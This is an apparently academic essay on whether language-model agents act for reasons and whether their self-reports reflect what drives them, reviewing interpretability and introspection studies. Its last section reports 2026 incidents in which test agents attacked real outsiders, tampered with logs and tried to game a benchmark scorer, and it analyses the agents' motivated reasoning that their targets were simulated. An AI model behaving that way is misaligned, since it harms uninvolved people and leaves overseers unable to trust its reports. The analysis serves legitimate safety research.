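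The added sentence may not have worked by giving the model a reason, either, since it named a move without mentioning any fact about the grid. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models correct working followed by a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion weights followed the wrong answer 63% to 100% of the time, compared with 30% for one with 14 billion and about 1% for one with 32 billion. Since gpt-oss-20b has about 20 billion, it may sometimes have simply copied the move it was told was correct. Scalena and colleagues' altered numbers are better evidence that the content of reasoning matters, although some of those numbers may have been the answer itself.

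### What a failed edit can show

The grid researchers warn that their failed edits don't show that the model ignored the information in its activations. A study from the following month suggests they were right to be careful. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b and two Qwen models on a smaller grid and in a simulated online shop. They trained probes to detect the best available action. In 37.5% of grid states, gpt-oss-20b preferred a worse move even though a probe could read the best one from its activations. In 0.1%, the model preferred the best move but the probe failed to detect it.

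Luo and colleagues first shifted the activations along the direction the probe used, which had small and inconsistent effects. They then compared activations on matched grids where a particular cell was either free or blocked, and learned how the activations normally change when a move gets better or worse. Applying that change influenced the models' choices more consistently, especially in later layers. Using it to steer the models towards the moves their probes favoured raised the success rate from 58% to 64% for gpt-oss-20b and from 14% to 30% for the smaller Qwen model.

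The direction in a model's internal states that best reveals a piece of information need not be the one through which that information affects behaviour, just as moving a thermometer's needle doesn't heat the room. If an edit along the first direction fails to change behaviour, the model may still be using the information through another.

Even a successful edit shows only that a state *can* change the choice, not that it produced the original one. In the cases Luo and colleagues wanted to correct, the model had the information but still made the worse move.

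Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a similar gap in repeated two-player games. In about 95% of games, acting on the opponent's strategy as decoded from the model's activations would have earned more than the model's own play. Steering the activations towards a different belief about the opponent moved play in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Beliefs written in the prompt affected play more strongly, but didn't reliably improve it.

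*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes evidence that edits may also leave some of the targeted information in place or damage other information. In the grid study, skipping one component of a single layer changed the model's move in up to 29.2% of cases, more than any of the targeted edits did. A changed move is therefore weak evidence unless the new move is the one the edit was supposed to produce.

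A failed edit shows that this particular change, at this place in the network, was not enough. The failure is more informative if the engineer knows that the same kind of edit works elsewhere in the model. She could first check that copying in the activations for an urgent patch makes the maintenance agent restart the server. She could then try to remove the backup state at several layers, on nights with no other job running. If the agent still waited, the state she had removed probably wasn't what made it wait. The grid researchers had no edit that they already knew would work on gpt-oss-20b.

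### Which state, if any, was the reason

The grid study offers several candidates for the agent's reason. A belief that the door is open has the right content to be a reason, because an open door counts in favour of going through it. The study shows that probes can read such beliefs, but not that the beliefs led to the move. The estimated values are weaker candidates, because the researchers inferred them from the model's choices and they may not match any state the model uses.

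The settled preference for a move predicts the final move very well, but it is closer to a decision than to a reason. Someone who says she turned left because she had already decided to hasn't given her reason for turning left.

The evidence of an effect is strongest for the written reasoning. It can contain real considerations, such as a wall in the way, and the model reads its own text as it continues. The agent's reason could therefore be a consideration in that text, represented in activations that the edits missed. But the researchers replaced long stretches of reasoning or added a verdict, so they can't tell which consideration mattered. A better test would change "the cell above is open" to "the cell above is blocked" and leave everything else alone. If the model then chose another route, and patching could locate the state responsible, we would have good reason to think it had originally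 gone up because the cell was open.

### An influence that models rarely mention

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, studied an influence that models usually did not acknowledge in their responses. They asked two models whether the writers of personal stories were in the wrong. In half the prompts, the user added that he thought the writer was in the wrong but was curious what the model thought. The remark lowered accuracy, measured against the judgements of an online community, from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a small DeepSeek model. In 500 responses to prompts with the remark, a keyword search followed by manual checks found that Gemma had acknowledged it in at least 4 and DeepSeek in at least 113.

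Two answers to the same prompt can differ by chance, so Im and colleagues kept each answer fixed. At every token, they compared the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the user's remark in the prompt. They then trained a small additional network to edit the activations halfway through the model, so that the model's probabilities matched those for the other version of the prompt. Many of the edits that mattered most were in the question itself or at spaces, line breaks and punctuation marks, rather than at words that expressed the argument.

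They checked this by transplanting the model's own activations between the two versions at those places. This removed 16.2% of the difference in probabilities for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Transplanting activations at the same number of randomly chosen tokens had a much smaller effect. This is evidence that internal states carry part of an influence that is seldom mentioned in the model's output, though the transplants left more than 80% of that influence uncaptured.

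Im and colleagues also trained a version of the additional network to match activations instead of probabilities. This version matched the activations better but the behaviour worse. It removed 20.4% of the difference in probabilities for DeepSeek, compared with 47.8% for the original version, and increased the difference for Gemma. Editing one internal state to be more similar to another may therefore still fail to reproduce the behaviour that the other state produces.

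It is less clear whether the remark was one of the model's reasons. Another person's opinion can be evidence, so a model might reasonably give it weight. The remark might also work more like a mood, as it does for Sandis's Professor Moody, who marks a reference down because his mood makes it seem pedestrian. In one example, transplanting activations to remove the remark's influence made Gemma more likely to describe the writer as feeling "guilt" after an apology, and less likely to use "suspicious". That fits the comparison with Moody, though it is only one example. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have the user add that he hasn't read the story. His opinion would then be worthless as evidence, so a model that had been treating it as evidence should ignore it.

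### Whether changes of preference show an ability to refrain

Suppose the grid agent would go left if interrupted halfway through its reasoning, but it keeps reasoning and eventually goes up. It was able to go left and, at the halfway point, was disposed to do so. So on a literal reading of the definition, it refrained from going left.

But a change of preference may not be a response to anything. The model generated its reasoning with random sampling, so some changes could come from chance differences in wording. In a smaller set of decisions, the researchers checked whether the model's answers to questions about nearby walls, the key and the door changed along with its preference. At least one answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse in only 14 of 682 changes of preference. The preference moved from a best move to a worse one 161 times and from a worse move to a best one 182 times.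 If the model had mostly been responding to good reasons, one would expect a bigger difference.

Those questions could have missed some good reasons for a change of preference, though. A model might correctly represent the position of every nearby wall and still switch its preference after calculating that a route is too long. Scalena and colleagues also found that gpt-oss-20b's temporary answers to mathematics problems were far from random. Many of them recurred, often at similar points, when it solved the same problem again. Some changes of preference are therefore probably real revisions. But someone who drops a wrong answer halfway through a sum has corrected a mistake, and we wouldn't normally say she refrained from giving it.

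Commitment doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to refrain, either, because it is defined only by the model's preference not changing again in that run. Adding a single sentence often changed the preferred move, even when the move the model had settled on had a probability of at least 95%. The choice was therefore still open to influence, though perhaps not to reasons.

The engineer could let the maintenance agent read about the backup first and the urgent patch later, and make it choose at several points along the way. If it favoured waiting until it learned of the patch and then switched to restarting, she could use a probe to check that it still registered the backup. She could also replace the activations for the patch with those for a trivial update. If the agent then went back to waiting, that would be good evidence that it had held back from acting on the backup because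 of the patch.

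## Comparing what models report with what moves them

Once the engineer knows which state made the maintenance agent wait, she can compare it with the agent's own explanation. The agent's remark about company policy was not faithful, because it didn't match how the agent decided. It was also not grounded, because it didn't come from what made the agent wait.

A report can also be faithful without being grounded. The ten-line script's log message is both, but suppose a separate program checked the list of jobs itself and wrote the log. Its messages would normally be just as accurate. But if someone set the variable that the script acts on to "no backup" during a backup, the script would restart the server while the log still read "waiting: backup running". Nobody could discover this by comparing the log with the script's normal behaviour.

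### Preferences that common sense can't guess

Reports about ordinary choices are hard to test, because a model that gives size as its reason for choosing a flat may just be repeating what most people would say. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by giving models random preferences. They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between flats, for example, and Thor between fridges. The options differed in five attributes, and each character had a hidden weight between −100 and 100 for every attribute. The character preferred the option with the higher score:

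score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each w is a weight, and each x is the option's value for that attribute, put on a common scale. Suppose a character choosing hotels cares only about noise, with a weight of 100, and guest ratings, with a weight of −60. This character likes noise and bad reviews, which common sense wouldn't predict. If hotel A is 0.3 noisier than hotel B and its ratings are 0.4 higher, A's score is higher by 100 × 0.3 − 60 × 0.4 = 6, so the character picks A.

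The models learned from 50 choices per character and never saw the weights. The researchers then had the models choose between new options and inferred the weights they were using from those choices. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't look back at their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they weighed each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models used and those they reported, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

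| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports from the original models, which had not learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The further training also helped with 100 new characters whose tastes the models had to guess, with the correlation for GPT-4o rising from 0.46 to 0.71. The highest figure that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80, from the experiments by Morris and colleagues.

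The researchers don't claim that the models were introspecting. When a model learned to choose as Macbeth would, it might also have learned to describe Macbeth's tastes, and its descriptions might not depend on whatever produced its choices.

### Choosing well before reporting well

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The weights of these models are public, so the researchers could save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and examine their internals. They trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed.

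One prompt told the model to imagine being Prometheus and choose between two hotels, which differed in distance from the centre, room size, guest rating, noise and age. Another, in a fresh context, showed a pair of hotels and asked for five numbers between −100 and 100 instead of a choice. The training included only choices, never reports. Atkinson and colleagues measured two correlations:

- **Decision performance** compares the character's hidden weights with the weights that best explain the model's choices.
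- **Faithfulness** compares the weights that best explain the model's choices with the weights it reports.

After 1,000 training steps, a model with 32 billion weights had a decision performance of 0.82 and a faithfulness of 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to act on the characters' preferences before it learned to describe them well.

This run used the best of 15 combinations of training settings, which the researchers chose partly for its faithfulness. The results were weaker in their comparison of model sizes, which used standard settings. Models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights all reached a decision performance of about 0.9. Before the training, all but the smallest had been more faithful than chance, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Learning random preferences broke that connection, and only the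 largest model began to recover. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights ended with negative faithfulness, meaning they tended to report the opposite of the preferences they acted on. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

The delay may also be peculiar to Qwen3. In training runs of Google's Gemma-4, either the two correlations rose together or faithfulness stayed low. Some runs therefore ended with a model that chose well but inaccurately reported what drove its choices, and none showed Qwen3's late improvement in faithfulness.

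### Where the model keeps the preferences

A language model processes its input in a series of layers, 64 of them in the largest Qwen3 model here. Atkinson and colleagues switched off the adapter in more and more layers to see when the choices and reports changed. Both changed five or six layers earlier in the later checkpoint than in the first. The researchers suggest that the model already has some way of putting preferences into words, but that this works only for preferences that are available early enough.

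The researchers tested this on a model with 14 billion weights and 40 layers, which couldn't report its preferences after they trained all its layers. Its reports became much more faithful when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, but faithfulness was about zero or negative when they trained only later layers. This is better evidence than the difference between the two checkpoints, because the researchers controlled which layers could store the preferences.

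To see whether choices and reports used the same parts of the network, the researchers trained 32 pairs of small additional adapters, each pair on a new character. One adapter in each pair went on top of the early checkpoint and the other on top of the late one. Adapters on both checkpoints led to good choices, but only those on the late checkpoint led to faithful reports. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports, then calculated how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning identical proportions and 0 meaning no similarity.

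The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. In the faithful models, the contributions to both tasks peaked at layer 38. In the unfaithful models, the contributions to reports also peaked there, but the contributions to choices peaked at layer 49.

These contributions were estimates, so the researchers also kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the adapter on the other. The faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their full effect.

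The faithful reports therefore seem to be at least partly grounded. But the two groups' scores overlap, so we can't tell from a score whether a particular model's reports are grounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator". The groups' underlying checkpoints had also trained for different lengths of time, which could affect how much the two tasks share for reasons other than grounding. To remove that difference, the researchers compared characters within the early checkpoint. The characters it described more faithfully showed more sharing, but the correlation was only 0.197.

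### Whether the early checkpoint acted for reasons

This experiment comes closer than any other to showing a system acting on states it cannot report. The early checkpoint's learned preferences explain its choices well, and removing the layers that hold those preferences changes the choices. The preferences are therefore explanatory states on every account considered so far.

It is less clear that the model couldn't report the preferences. In the main experiments, it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. When Atkinson and colleagues allowed it to reason first, faithfulness stayed comparatively high and the early collapse didn't appear. They tested this on only one training run, and they don't say how the reasoning helped. The model may have imagined a few choices and inferred the preferences from them.

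If so, the early checkpoint couldn't state its preferences immediately but could work them out. That might satisfy someone who requires only a general ability to report one's reasons, but not Keeling, who wants agents to know their reasons in a way that an observer of their choices doesn't. Written reasoning also isn't necessarily a record of what moved a model, since the agent in the grid study usually settled on a move well before stating one in its text.

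The experiment didn't test the refraining requirement. The model could only pick one of two options, and no prompt gave it a reason to go against a character's tastes. A researcher could add to the prompt that Prometheus, who likes noise, has promised to meet a friend at the quieter hotel. If the model then chose the quieter hotel, and went back to noisy ones when there was no promise, that would be good evidence of reasons-responsiveness. The model might well fail this test, because the hidden weights determined every choice it learned from.

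A travel agent who books a noisy hotel because her client likes noise is acting for a reason, even if she doesn't like noise herself. Similarly, the model's reason might be Prometheus's preference for noise. But the travel agent has a belief about her client that she could also use to recommend a bar. Nobody checked whether the early checkpoint could use what it had learned for anything except choosing hotels. If it couldn't, the name "Prometheus" may have only triggered a habit.

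This also affects what the inaccurate reports mean. A model that misdescribes Prometheus's tastes is more like a travel agent who misdescribes a client than like someone who is wrong about her own motives. Plunkett and colleagues mention an earlier study that comes closer to testing whether models know their own motives. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to seek or avoid risk, and the models then described themselves accordingly.

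Suppose, though, that we treat the preferences as the model's own. If acting for a reason required being able to report it immediately, the model would have begun to act for reasons somewhere between step 1,000 and step 3,000, even though its choices changed only a little. That is hard to believe if it gained only a way of describing what it was already doing. But it may also have become able to use the preferences more widely, since preferences stored in earlier layers are available to more of the network. On the account of belief that Dung borrows, information has to be able to combine with other information and motives. The improved reports would then be a sign that the model had acquired something like a belief about Prometheus, rather than what made the preference a reason. One could test this by asking the late checkpoint to recommend a bar to Prometheus, to see whether it combines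 the preferences with other information.

### Accurate reports that bypass the state

When researchers train a model to have a preference and then ask the model about it, the training may have changed the model's report independently of the preference. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes this problem in detail. Training on risky choices, for instance, might make a model take risks and separately make it describe itself as a risk-taker. Morris and Plunkett compare this to someone who correctly says that she is relying on a mental shortcut, but only because she has read in a popular psychology book that people generally do.

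Morris and Plunkett originally thought that one experiment clearly avoided the problem. In it, Jack Lindsey added the activations for a concept to the language model Claude and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A reader objected that the added concept might incline the model to talk about it, and that answering "yes" would give it the chance. Lindsey changed the prompt so that the model could talk about a concept of its choice even if it answered "no", and got similar results. Morris and Plunkett think this helps, but they added a note that the original experiment might not avoid the problem.

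Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*. They trained models to report the value of a single internal activation. After ordinary training on correct values, the reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers changed the activation's value while the model was running, the reports mostly did not match the new value if the activation was in a late layer. The models had presumably learned to estimate the value from other information, like the logging program that checks the list of jobs for itself.

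When the training also included replaced values, the reports followed the replacements much more closely. They also became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, where an estimate based on something other than the value itself is more likely to be wrong. But the ability didn't extend to activations or layers that the training hadn't covered.

This makes the improvement from 0.54 to 0.74 in the earlier study harder to interpret. Training a model on correct reports can make its reports more accurate without making them depend on the state they describe.

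### Five more tests from 2026

Researchers have studied models' reports in several other ways. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its next answer. Szeider (*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, 2026) changed the wording around a task and checked whether models' reports about their own state changed with it. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (*Introspective Coupling*, 2026) examined whether a model's explanations change to match when its behaviour changes. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026) rewarded models for mentioning what had influenced them. Ferrara (*Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, 2026) altered models' activations and asked the models whether anything had changed.

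| Study | Models | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mayne and colleagues, February | 18 | Explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the observers' wrong predictions |
| Szeider, March | 4 | Reported distress fell by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale after models used a tool that did nothing for the task |
| Guo and colleagues, June | Mainly Qwen3-8B | Where old and new behaviour differed, explanations matched the new behaviour in 63% to 82% of cases |
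| Cheah and colleagues, July | 2 | The correlation between being influenced by a phrase and mentioning it rose from near zero to as much as 0.664 |
| Ferrara, August | 8 | Models distinguished real changes from sham ones with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance |

In the first study, a model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Another model then predicted the first model's answer when one or two details were changed. The explanations helped, but so did explanations by unrelated models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations eliminated 35.9% of the wrong predictions, and other models' explanations eliminated 31.7%. Across the five families, the difference was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so another model's explanation could have provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. This is close to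 Nisbett and Wilson's view of people's explanations. The remaining tenth is some evidence of self-knowledge.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women. It explained that it shouldn't intervene when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed.

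Szeider gave four models a task that was secretly impossible and had them rate their distress each time they used a tool. One tool was described as clearing "processing strain", though it had no effect on the task. All four models reported less distress after using it. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had a smaller effect or none. The models may have written ratings that fitted the description without reflecting any internal change. But as Szeider points out, the description may have changed something inside the models that the ratings then tracked, much as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It also concerns models' reports about their condition rather than about why they chose something.

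Guo and colleagues have the best evidence of the five for grounded reports. They trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change if some part of the prompt, such as a hint from the user, were removed. The training examples described the model's behaviour before training, which then shifted somewhat as training went on. The model mostly described its new behaviour, whereas it would have kept describing the old behaviour if it had merely been imitating its training examples. After learning to answer a set of nonsense questions, it could also say how a hint had affected 90.5% of those answers, although nobody had trained it to explain them.

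The researchers also copied activations from one prompt to another and measured the effects on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89. In a model trained without pressure to keep its behaviour close to the original, they correlated at 0.527, and the explanations fitted the model's old behaviour better than its new behaviour. The successful model may have worked by silently computing how it would answer without the hint. Its report would still be grounded, because it would depend on the same processes that produce its answers.

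Cheah and colleagues added phrases such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" to questions. With ordinary training, models learned to say whether a phrase had changed their answer when asked directly, but their explanations still left the phrase out. Reinforcement learning, with a reward for mentioning a phrase only when it had made a difference, taught them to include it. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers decided which phrases were influential by looking at the model before training. The scores may have risen partly because the model's decisions drifted towards those labels. When the phrase was a user's opinion, the paper gives identical figures for the direct question and for the explanations (0.664 for one model and 0.607 for the other), so one pair may be a copying error.

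In Ferrara's experiment, the models' activations contained information about whether a change had taken place, but their answers didn't reflect it. Probes detected changes from the activations with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. One model gave the same answer every time it was asked whether something had changed, but it reported less confidence when there had been a real change. Its confidence distinguished real changes from sham ones with a score of 0.647. After training on reports of this kind, a version of the same model correctly identified all 100 real changes and all 100 sham ones in a new set.

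### Why the results seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in where each model had to find the answer. Mayne, Guo, Cheah and their colleagues asked about things in the prompt, such as a patient's age or a user's hint. A model can reread the prompt and judge what probably mattered, or work out how it would have answered without that information. Ferrara's changes were not in the prompt, and ordinary training doesn't encourage a model to describe such events. Prometheus's preferences were not in the prompt either, but they affected choices the model could imagine making.

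The maintenance agent has states of both sorts. It has a fair chance of naming the running backup, because the backup is mentioned in its text. But its learned preference for keeping backups intact is only in its weights, so it could describe that preference as badly as the early checkpoint described Prometheus's. The engineer would learn little about either state from a failure on Ferrara's test.

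Training also accounts for a large part of the differences. Untrained models did badly at reporting changes to their activations and at mentioning users' hints, and trained ones did far better. So the untrained models' failures don't show that language models can't make such reports. But Tang and colleagues found that training can also produce accurate reports that aren't grounded, so it matters how a study checked the reports. Guo and colleagues' check was demanding because the model's behaviour had moved away from the examples it learned from.

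The studies also used different standards. Mayne and colleagues measured whether explanations help on average, while Szeider looked for a single irrelevant influence. Explanations can help on average even when a model is open to irrelevant influence, so both results could hold for the same model.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object to a common way of testing models' explanations, which is to change a prompt slightly and treat an unexpected answer as evidence against the explanation. This assumes that a model handles similar prompts in similar ways, but removing a comma can change a model's answer, so the explanation might still have been right about the original prompt. Answers also vary between runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this variation for Qwen3-32B. Perfect knowledge of the model's most likely answers would have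 eliminated 77.8% of the wrong predictions, while its explanations eliminated 35.6%, so random variation explains only part of the shortfall.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that models' explanations reflect introspection, because they think models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. Ferrara's results fit this claim as a description of what models do by default. But Tang and colleagues trained models whose reports changed when the researchers changed the activation, which is hard to reconcile with the claim if it also covers what models could do.

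The engineer could test the maintenance agent's reports by finding an edit to the backup state that makes the agent restart at one, applying it on some nights and not on others, and asking each time what the agent had taken into account. She would have to turn the edit off before the agent answered, so that it couldn't change the words directly, and hide the list of jobs, so that the agent couldn't just read it again. If the agent mentioned the backup only on the nights when the state was intact, its report would very probably be grounded. If it cited company policy every time, she would know that its explanation didn't depend on what had made it wait.

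## Investigations of why AI agents misbehaved in real incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents in cybersecurity tests attacked people and companies unconnected to the tests. Investigators had to explain why, mostly from records of what the agents had done and written. The Decoder reports that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and circumstances produced them.

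Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran one with internet access switched on, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 mistook an outside software project for part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected outsiders in 9 of 43 runs.

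Anthropic had four incidents of its own. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as the exercise's fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into an outsider's system and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. The fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

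The largest incident was at OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Inferring a motive from what the agents kept doing

OpenAI reported that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, concluded instead that the motive was to understand how the benchmark's scoring program worked.

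The order of events supports METR's explanation. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had a cheat for the whole benchmark within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. If the agents had only needed solutions, they would have had little reason to continue once they had a general cheat. Not knowing whether the scorer would accept it would have given them a good reason to study the scorer.

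Ward and colleagues' test for intention similarly checks whether an agent would still act if it were already sure of the outcome. Here the agents had no guarantee that the cheat would work, so some may still have wanted real solutions as a fallback in case the scorer rejected it. Researchers could separate the two motives by repeating the episode in a closed simulation, giving the agents every solution, and checking whether they still targeted the scorer.

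It is also unclear whose motive this was. noze reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. An agent that joined late might have been following other agents' plans, with no aim of its own concerning the scorer. Some of the about 500 agents that stayed out may never have come across the plan, in which case they didn't refrain from joining. The record of who did what also isn't fully reliable, because 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

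### Whether the models believed they were in a simulation

Anthropic found its first three incidents in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew this explanation and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said they believed.

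The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of a real system. It had described 72% as part of a simulation and had not addressed whether the rest were real.

That comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The copies hadn't read the prompt, and an agent with good grounds to expect a simulation should interpret an ambiguous sign differently from one without them. But the prompt matters less as evidence accumulates. Suppose it justifies odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each new sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent signs would multiply the odds that the internet is real by 2¹⁰, bringing them to about 10 to 1 in favour. In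 practice the signs aren't fully independent, because a thorough simulation would fake many of them at once. Still, Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's technical report, lists 15 of the model's arguments that the researchers considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects have one. All 15 favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, which the researchers call "motivated reasoning".

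A bad argument for a true conclusion would be easy to overlook, though, and the maintainer was in fact real. Replays of the incident provide better evidence. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 increasingly said that the maintainer was simulated. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed in those 25 replays, and judged that the observations counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays and supported a link in only one.

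### Considerations that a model can state but that don't move it

During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, or that the attack would affect real people. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the outside world, so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether the attack would harm a real person.

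With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 described the attack as out of scope and harmful more than half the time. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. The model behaved like system B in the four-cell test, even with a strong reason not to attack.

Atkinson and colleagues' early checkpoint acted on preferences that it couldn't report. Mythos 5, by contrast, said when asked that the harm to the maintainer was a reason to stop, but this didn't change what it did. The harm was a normative reason to stop but not a motivating one. A correct answer to "Would this hurt anyone?" is therefore poor evidence that the agent will hold back.

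The result depends partly on what the researchers asked the models. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in only three models.

One possible explanation is that the model's reasoning didn't address the harm. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replays with an attack contained any written reasoning about harm to real people. But the original incident did include such reasoning. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* quotes Mythos 5 as first ruling out one method because it would cause real-world harm. Mythos 5 later wrote that "the consequences are genuine" and carried on.

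Anthropic interrupted its own Mythos 5 transcript to question the model directly. When the model admitted some chance of real harm, the investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it fell back on saying that everything was certainly simulated, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. The possibility of harm can't have been missing, because it was in the text the model continued from. But the admission was often just a hedge, such as a 10% chance.

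These retreats also suggest that harm had some influence, since it is otherwise unclear why the model would have needed to argue it away. Fileva's Jane, who reads her sister's letter out of curiosity, would have been deterred if she hadn't been able to tell herself that she was protecting her sister. The simulation story may have worked the same way for Mythos 5. If so, removing it should stop the attack, and Anthropic's edits to the transcripts partly test this.

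| Model and added information | Went ahead without it | Went ahead with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5: signs that the internet was real | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5: a flat statement that the system was real | About 45% | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7: a record showing that the company was long established | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7: a notice that access was not permitted | 69% | 23%, nearly all only reading data |
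| Opus 4.7: a note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

With the signs of realism, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its actions did not clearly change. Only the flat statement, which ruled out the simulation story, stopped the original plan. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of replays. This fits the comparison with Jane fairly well, although a flat statement may also work because it is hard to miss.

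Opus 4.7 usually said instead that the company was real and that it had permission for the attack. By List's test, its apparent belief that it had permission made a difference to the attack, but its belief about whether the company was real did not. When the investigators asked who had given permission, it always admitted that nobody had.

### The same consideration at different times

A warning that fails during an attack might have worked before it began. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time without a prior warning about harm to real people and 13% of the time with one. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when given explicit evidence that the developers were real.

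AISI's replays also began with the attack under way, so they show only that harm rarely influences what Mythos 5 does at that stage. Anthropic calls this "momentum", and had found a similar effect with instructions in its September experiments. A reminder of the exercise's limits made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns after the reminder.

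By the weak standard of reasons-responsiveness, Mythos 5 could have refrained from attacking. In AISI's replays, supplementing the 16 clarifications with an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 cases. It is harder to say whether Mythos 5 meets Fischer and Ravizza's moderate standard, which depends on the mechanism that produced the attack. Mythos 5 recognised the harm when it answered questions, but it isn't clear that it uses the same mechanism to answer questions as to carry out a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have carried over less well to long tasks, though they couldn't test this without details of the training.

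The reasons models gave for not attacking also help show whether they were exercising restraint. In AISI's wider set of 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Opus 5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote about practical obstacles. An agent that doesn't attack only because of practical obstacles hasn't refrained from attacking, so if the models' written reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5's 0% is weaker evidence of restraint than Opus 5's 1%.

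### How far the incidents can be generalised

Investigators chose these cases because something had gone wrong. Replaying one transcript 25 times gives a better estimate of what a model does, but only in that situation. The estimate is also imprecise, since a model that continued 89% of the time would have about a 5% chance of continuing in all 25 replays.

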